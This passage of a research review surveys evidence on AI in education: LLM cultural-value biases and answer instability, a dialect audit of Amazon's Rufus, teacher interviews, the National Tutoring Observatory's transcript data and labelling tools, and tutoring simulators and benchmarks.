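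For 29% of countries, though, cultural prompting did not bring GPT-4o closer. When the team asked it to answer as a Finn, its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, about the same as its average distance from all countries when the prompt named none. Some of the other large increases were in rich European countries near the model's default, including Switzerland and Luxembourg. But Taiwan's distance also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, so users can't assume that the prompt helps wherever the default fits badly.

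### Unstable answers and newer models

The most serious objection to this kind of test is that an LLM's survey answers may depend on how researchers word and format the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models, including GPT-4o, 180 opinion questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

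Tao and colleagues used ten wordings, but these varied only the description of the respondent, so they don't address this objection. The team acknowledged that this was not a comprehensive test of wording.

Khan and colleagues also questioned whether prompting can make a model represent a country. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. Some of the gap may arise because a country's average can fall between two answer options, while a model has to choose one. Even so, the result suggests that naming a country in the prompt is not enough. Khan and colleagues do not claim that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid, and say that they may be valid in specific circumstances.

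*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the mapping with twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small models that anyone can download. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all fell on the self-expression side, so the lean is not unique to OpenAI's models, though this study also asked every question in English.

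The exact positions were much less reliable. Just making the instruction friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.41 units, about as much as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the original study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer to the question about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the noise in each model's answers with the differences between models, and found that the noise was larger in 42% of cases. This makes it risky to claim that one model is more Scandinavian than another, but it doesn't undermine the models' general lean. If all the models have similar values, the differences between them will be small, and even modest noise will exceed them.

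The best recent evidence on naming a country comes from *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), which tested four newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. The models were asked what share of a population would choose each option, rather than for one answer from an average person, which would force a national average into a whole number.

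The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of their map. When the prompt named no country, the models were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. Naming the country cut that distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units, a reduction of 61% to 71%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the earlier study. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but the different countries and better question format may also contribute.

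Asking for shares may also make wording matter less. Daryani and colleagues cite Liu and others (2026), who found correlations above 0.96 between answers to original and reworded prompts. This partly answers Khan and colleagues, at least for this format.

Some of the bias remained even when the prompt named the country. Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression, and four of the five least accurate placements were in East and Southeast Asia, including Taiwan's. The models' portrayals of countries were also out of date, on average matching surveys taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one.

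Values surveys don't establish how LLMs respond when someone asks for help. People's answers to these surveys correlate with some of their behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of LLMs. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* provides a little evidence from a more practical task. It reports that LLMs judged depression to be more severe when the researchers described the same case in English instead of Chinese. Cultural prompts also seemed to affect the judgements, though possibly only in some models.

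### A shopping chatbot and English dialects

In their award-winning dialect audit, Harvey and colleagues tested whether Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, works equally well for people who write in different kinds of English. Earlier researchers had given LLMs tweets in African American English and versions that paid workers had rewritten in standard English. Harvey and colleagues found that the workers often removed swear words and made the tweets more formal, so a model might respond differently for reasons unrelated to dialect.

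The researchers started with questions that Amazon had published as examples for shoppers. A rule-based program called Multi-VALUE, built on linguists' records of 51 dialects, rewrote the questions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. The team then removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors, one step at a time. This produced 720 prompts, which they entered by hand into Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's mobile app. They recorded whether each answer was wrong and whether it showed uncertainty, for example by asking for more details.

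Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard English. It also gave more unsure answers to prompts in Indian and Singaporean English. Its answers were worse when prompts contained typing errors, and worst when those prompts were also in dialect.

Many of Rufus's errors came from questions that omitted the verb "to be", as African American and Singaporean English often do. When questions about a particular product left out the verb, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 25 of 36 wrong, each time searching for other products instead of answering. It got 6 of 108 wrong when they included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?"

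No speakers of these dialects took part, and the team claims only a bias against text in a dialect, not against the people who use it. Real users may write differently, or adapt once the chatbot misunderstands them. The team found no significant gap for Chicano English, but this result means little because the program left many of those prompts unchanged.

Still, this audit can show that Rufus gave worse service, because a shopper can check on the product page whether the jacket is washable. On the values map, GPT-4o's distance of 4.10 from Jordan doesn't show that any Jordanian got worse help. The audit also identifies a problem that Amazon could fix by training Rufus to handle a missing verb, whereas the distance gives OpenAI little idea of what to fix.

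The survey method has the advantage of breadth. Tao and colleagues automatically compared five models with 107 countries and found a lean that no single task would have revealed. Harvey and colleagues tested one chatbot, Amazon's Rufus, doing one job. They also tried an easier method, building a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and instructions posted online. The copy agreed with the real chatbot over 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty, but it had no access to Amazon's products, so they couldn't check whether its answers were right.

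Auditors using the method in education would also have to redefine good service. A shopping assistant fails if it doesn't answer a direct question, but Harvey and colleagues point out that a tutoring chatbot may be right to withhold the answer so that the student can work it out.

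## Evidence from teachers, students and tutoring sessions

In a 2023 commentary, Kizilcec argued that progress with AI in education depends on understanding educators. For *Don't Forget the Teachers*, he, Harvey and Koenecke interviewed 23 educators and six educational technology developers from six different organisations about the harm that LLMs might do in schools. The interviews took place between November 2023 and February 2024.

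### What worries teachers

The interviewers first asked an open question about harms, then asked directly about toxic or biased text, privacy violations and false statements if the person hadn't mentioned them. All six developers were working to address these technical harms, which they can look for in a model's output. Some filtered out toxic text and personal information, and others used the model only to write material that a person would check before students saw it.

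Teachers had met these problems too, and ten had noticed false statements themselves. But most felt able to deal with them, for example by checking material first or discussing a biased answer with the class. They were much less sure what to do about the wider effects of LLMs on schools, which the interviewers had mostly not prompted them to discuss:

| Possible harm | Educators who raised it unprompted, out of 23 | Did any developer raise it? |
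|---|---|---|
| More work for educators | 17 | No |
| Less learning, especially of critical thinking | 15 | Yes |
| Less say for educators over the tools they use | At least 11 | No |
| Weaker social development | 7 | No |
| Wider gaps between rich and poor schools | 5 | No |

Much of the extra work was finding out which tools were any good. Teachers' most pressing worry about privacy also differed from developers'. Developers tried to stop their tools from collecting personal details, while some educators feared that a child would tell a chatbot about abuse instead of an adult who could step in.

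The interview questions may explain part of the gap. The researchers asked developers about their own products and educators about tools they had used in class, and the developer of a maths chatbot can't easily see how much time a teacher spends comparing it with its rivals. The researchers also acknowledge that six developers are too few to represent an industry. But the educators' worries don't seem to come from a general dislike of AI, since 14 of the 23 had a positive opinion of LLMs.

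All but two of the 29 interviewees were in the United States. Kizilcec's 2024 survey on generative AI covered Australia and Cyprus as well, but dealt only with assessment. Both studies were done early, when schools and universities had little experience with these tools.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec recommended that developers let teachers control how students use a tool, and that researchers help teachers build their own tools. They also wanted schools to consult teachers before buying anything, and regulators to publish independent reviews of LLM products. These reviews would save teachers some of the work of vetting, but reviewers would first need to know what good teaching by an LLM looks like.

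### Collecting tutoring sessions

Kizilcec told Sarlin that researchers know remarkably little about what even a human tutor should do when a student says "I'm confused". He wants to know whether a hint, a question or a worked example is most likely to help. Researchers know more about how large tutoring groups should be and how well whole programmes work, and have found that as programmes grow, they tend to help each student less. Kizilcec also thinks LLMs teach badly partly because their training data contains so little good teaching.

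The National Tutoring Observatory collects real tutoring sessions to address both problems. Kizilcec introduced it in a January 2025 webinar, described in AI-ALOE's *National Tutoring Observatory with Rene Kizilcec*. It lists six tutoring providers among its partners: Saga Education, UPchieve, Carnegie Learning, Third Space Learning, PLUS and Eedi. It aims to combine transcripts, audio and video with data on how students did afterwards.

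In November 2024, the Gates Foundation (2024) committed $3,921,000 to Cornell for this kind of work through a 24-month grant, whose original term has just ended. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the National Science Foundation have also supported the Observatory, according to *From Insight to Action* (Reich, Slama and Vanacore, 2026).

The first data release came in 2026. *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,654 maths transcripts from UPchieve, a non-profit that offers free online tutoring to low-income students in American middle and high schools. The transcripts contain 274,121 utterances from more than 4,000 hours of tutoring. Tutors produced 57% of the utterances and 67% of the text.

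This is the largest public collection of tutoring sessions so far, but it covers only one subject and one provider. It also contains only text, although UPchieve's students and tutors can work on a shared whiteboard. A remark such as "now move this to the other side" may be hard to understand without the equation.

Before releasing the transcripts, the team had to remove anything that could identify a student or tutor. They trained two language models to find names, ages, schools, addresses and other identifiers, and combined the results. On 100 transcripts that the models had not seen, the combined system missed about 23 of every 1,000 identifiers (a recall of 0.9773).

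Because the software misses some identifiers, the team has it replace the ones it finds with realistic substitutes. If it replaces 977 out of 1,000 names with invented ones, a reader can't easily tell which 23 are real, and any one name has only about a 2% chance of being real. Blacking out the 977 names would make it obvious that the remaining 23 were real. The protection is weaker within a single session. If the software changes a student's name nine times and misses it once, the one name that differs from the rest may identify the student.

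The software's precision, the share of flagged items that really were identifiers, was 0.9121, so about 88 of every 1,000 flagged items were false alarms. Replacing a harmless word usually does little damage, but in a maths lesson the software could flag a number in the problem as someone's age, and replacing it could make the rest of the conversation hard to follow.

### Labelling what tutors do

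To compare thousands of sessions, researchers need an agreed list of tutoring moves, the recognisable things tutors do. In *Tutor Move Taxonomy*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) drafted a list from earlier research, and two veteran teachers revised it while reading real transcripts.

| Type of move | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring support | Helps the tutor decide what to do next | Asking what the student already knows, planning an approach |
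| Learning support | Helps the student learn the material | Asking for an explanation, restating the student's idea, giving a hint, giving the answer |
| Social-emotional and motivational support | Keeps the student confident and willing to continue | Praising the student's method, acknowledging frustration |
| Logistical support | Keeps the session running | Dealing with a technical problem |

The learning-support moves range from those that make students think hardest, such as asking them to connect related ideas, to giving them the answer. The list also separates similar-looking questions, classing "Does that make sense?" as probing, because a student can answer yes without understanding, and "How did you get that?" as prompting, because it calls for an explanation.

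Zhou and colleagues measured how consistently the two teachers applied the list with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases where the annotators agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa rose from 0.65 in the first round to 0.78 in the second, after the teachers had discussed their disagreements and clarified some definitions. If chance alone would produce 20% agreement, a kappa of 0.78 means they agreed about 82% of the time. That is good for such fine distinctions, but these two teachers had helped write the rules, and newcomers might agree less often.

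The Observatory built Sandpiper, a tool that uses LLMs to label utterances, because two teachers can't label hundreds of thousands of them by hand. In *Sandpiper* (2026), Hedley, Pietrzak and colleagues explain that a researcher writes instructions and a list of allowed labels, then chooses the sessions and a model, such as GPT, Gemini or Claude. The model then labels individual utterances. Sandpiper checks that each response has the right format and uses the allowed labels. If a response fails, Sandpiper sends the model an error message and prompts it again.

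That check rejects labels that aren't on the list, but it doesn't detect when the model chooses the wrong label from the list. For example, if a tutor gives a hint and the model labels it "giving answer", the response still passes. To find such mistakes, researchers have people label some of the same sessions, and Sandpiper calculates kappa, precision and recall for the model against the human labels. Researchers can then revise the instructions and run them again. Once the results are good enough, they can mark the instructions as ready for wider use.

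Hedley and colleagues describe how the tool works but give no accuracy figures for it. They cite earlier research in which GPT-4 came close to human reliability on tutoring transcripts but was less reliable on rare or subtle categories. Kizilcec told Sarlin that an older version of Gemini was much worse than Claude and GPT at spotting praise, even with the same instructions. Anyone using Sandpiper therefore needs to check each model on each move, because a model with a high average score could still miss most of the praise.

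In May 2026, Reich and colleagues reported early results suggesting that tutors most often guide students through a problem to the correct solution. Tutors asked students to explain their process or reasoning in fewer than half of the sessions. In about 10%, they walked students through the steps and then gave them the answer.

### Why transcripts can't show what works

Transcripts can't establish that tutors should ask for more explanations, because tutors choose their moves to suit the student. Suppose a tutor asks 80 of 100 confident students to explain their reasoning, but only 20 of 100 struggling ones. Suppose also that 80% of the confident students and 40% of the struggling ones get the next problem right whether or not they are asked. Of the 100 students asked to explain, 72 will get the next problem right, compared with 48 of the 100 who weren't asked, but only because the tutor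 asked more of the confident students.

The same problem can make tutoring look harmful, because students ask for help when they are stuck. In *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring*, Vanacore, Groot and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this with data from Eedi, a maths platform where students can open a text chat with a human tutor. They compared 5,163 tutored problem attempts with 91,449 attempts at the same problems by students who never used a tutor.

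To compare students fairly, the team needed to know how much each one understood at that moment. They trained a neural network on the answer histories of a separate group of students to predict from a student's past answers whether they would get the next question right. They then used a causal forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to compare tutored students with untutored students who looked similar and estimate the effect of each session.

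Asking for a tutor raised the chance of getting the next problem right by about 4 percentage points on average, and the chance of getting the first problem on the next skill right by about 2.7 points. Those are decent gains for chats with a median length of just over four minutes. Students with weaker prior knowledge tended to gain more.

The estimates for individual sessions ranged from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 20. Some of that spread is probably noise, so the worst sessions may not have done that much damage. The method also assumes that the data capture every important difference between students who ask for help and students who don't, but students with identical records may still differ in, for example, motivation. The team's checks suggested that the average was fairly robust and, if anything, too low.

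Kizilcec praised TeachFX, an app that shows teachers how much they talk in class, and told Sarlin that it helps when teachers talk less and students talk more. On Eedi, however, the amount students talked was not a consistent sign of an effective session. These findings could both be true, since a short text chat is very different from a classroom, but talk time looks like a poor general measure of good tutoring.

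The Eedi study also estimates the effect of asking for a tutor, not of any particular tutoring move. Vanacore and colleagues point out that randomly refusing help to struggling students is often unethical. Randomly choosing between two reasonable kinds of help, such as a hint and a question, would avoid that problem, and an AI tutor could do this in very many sessions. Until someone runs such experiments, the Observatory will be much more useful for describing how tutors teach than for working out how they should.

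### Practice with simulated people

Kizilcec's lab has also built its own AI tools. MedSimAI lets medical students interview a simulated patient by voice or text and gives them detailed feedback. Medical schools normally hire actors to play patients, so students get few chances to practise. In *MedSimAI* (2025), Hicke, Sewell and colleagues studied 410 students at three schools, who completed 1,024 interviews.

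At one school, the average exam score for taking a patient's history was 82.8 in the year before MedSimAI and 88.8 in the first year with it. Staff said the tool was the biggest change to the course between those years, but the students were different and other things may have changed too. At a second school, the 88 students who volunteered to use MedSimAI did no better on the relevant parts of their exam than the 91 who didn't. Hicke and colleagues suggest that the tool may work better as part of a course than as an optional extra, though the first result could be partly due to a stronger year group. They cite a randomized trial of similar practice sessions that found a small benefit, which is probably a safer guide than either comparison.

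MedSimAI's scoring isn't ready for real exams. On a five-point scale, it matched trained human raters exactly 32.5% of the time and came within one point 64.1% of the time, so more than a third of its scores were off by at least two points. It correctly separated scores of 1 or 2 from scores of 3 or more 87% of the time. Like the dropout model's accuracy, that figure is hard to judge without knowing how many students scored 3 or more. Hicke and colleagues recommend using the scores for practice and for spotting students who need help.

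ChitterChatter, by the doctoral student Jadon Geathers, does something similar for spoken language practice. Teachers write conversations that fit their course, and students get immediate feedback. The teacher can see that a student has practised but can't listen in, which keeps the stakes low. By September 2026 it supported 32 languages and had users at Cornell, MIT and the University of Chicago, according to UW–Madison's *An Introduction to ChitterChatter*. Kizilcec told Sarlin that students like it, which is weak evidence that it improves their language skills.

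### Improving the chatbots students already use

Despite building these tools, Kizilcec told Sarlin that a specialised tool will never have as much impact as improving the largest AI companies' products, even if the specialised tool is much better designed. Millions of students already study with ChatGPT and similar chatbots, and he doesn't expect them to stop. He therefore wants companies such as Google and OpenAI to use the Observatory's data. He likes the idea of "study modes", in which a chatbot guides students towards an answer, but when he spoke to Sarlin, soon after the release of Gemini 3, he wasn't convinced that they worked well. Chatbots have changed since then.

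He also wants more teaching benchmarks, standard tests that let companies compare models and measure progress. He said no single score would be enough, because a tutor has to hold a student's attention, keep them motivated and correct their misconceptions at once. He proposed starting with a test of whether models can recognise tutoring moves in a transcript.

Recognising a good question would be a useful first step, but knowing when to ask one is much harder. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, tests the harder skill with a benchmark called TutorMoments. It takes a real tutoring session up to a point where the tutor had to make a decision, then has one LLM take over as tutor while another plays the student. Models told only to "tutor well" gave too much help and rarely pushed students to think harder. Clearer instructions improved their tutoring, but it still fell short of good human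 tutoring.

This supports Kizilcec's complaint that chatbots give answers too readily. But a simulated student doesn't learn anything, so the test can only show whether a model tutors the way experienced teachers recommend. Benchmarks built from tutoring moves will have the same weakness until researchers know which moves cause learning. Companies could train their models to ask for explanations just because tutors happen to ask good students for them.

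*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) challenges his strategy more directly. They looked at more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, none of which tested effects on students in American schools. In those studies, AI improved students' work while they were using it, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. Tools designed for teaching, such as chatbots that explain the reasoning step by step instead of giving the answer, looked more promising than general-purpose ones.

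Kizilcec could reply that a small improvement for many millions of students is worth more than a large one for a few thousand, and that a study mode puts the same kind of teaching design into a popular chatbot. But students can usually choose whether to use it, and a student who wants to finish homework quickly can go back to the ordinary chatbot and ask for the answer. A teacher who assigns a specialised tool has more control over what it gives away. His strategy therefore depends on companies making good teaching the default, at least for students, and many of their customers may prefer quick answers.

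Kizilcec insists that the aim is not to replace teachers, and he worries about what students lose when they turn to a device for help. His own office hours are emptier than ever, which he attributes to ChatGPT and similar tools, and he wants instructors to assign more group work so that students still talk to each other. Some of the educators interviewed in 2023–24 shared this worry. One, who had taught in juvenile detention, said that students shut out teachers who don't make a personal connection with them. If tutoring works partly through personal connection, a chatbot could copy every move on the Observatory's list and still help less than a person would.

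The Observatory's work may help human tutors sooner. Fesler and colleagues found that automated feedback can improve tutors' teaching and their students' results, and that AI support can be particularly effective for less experienced tutors. Tutoring companies already meet with the Observatory's researchers every month and want to know, among other things, whether their tutors follow their training.
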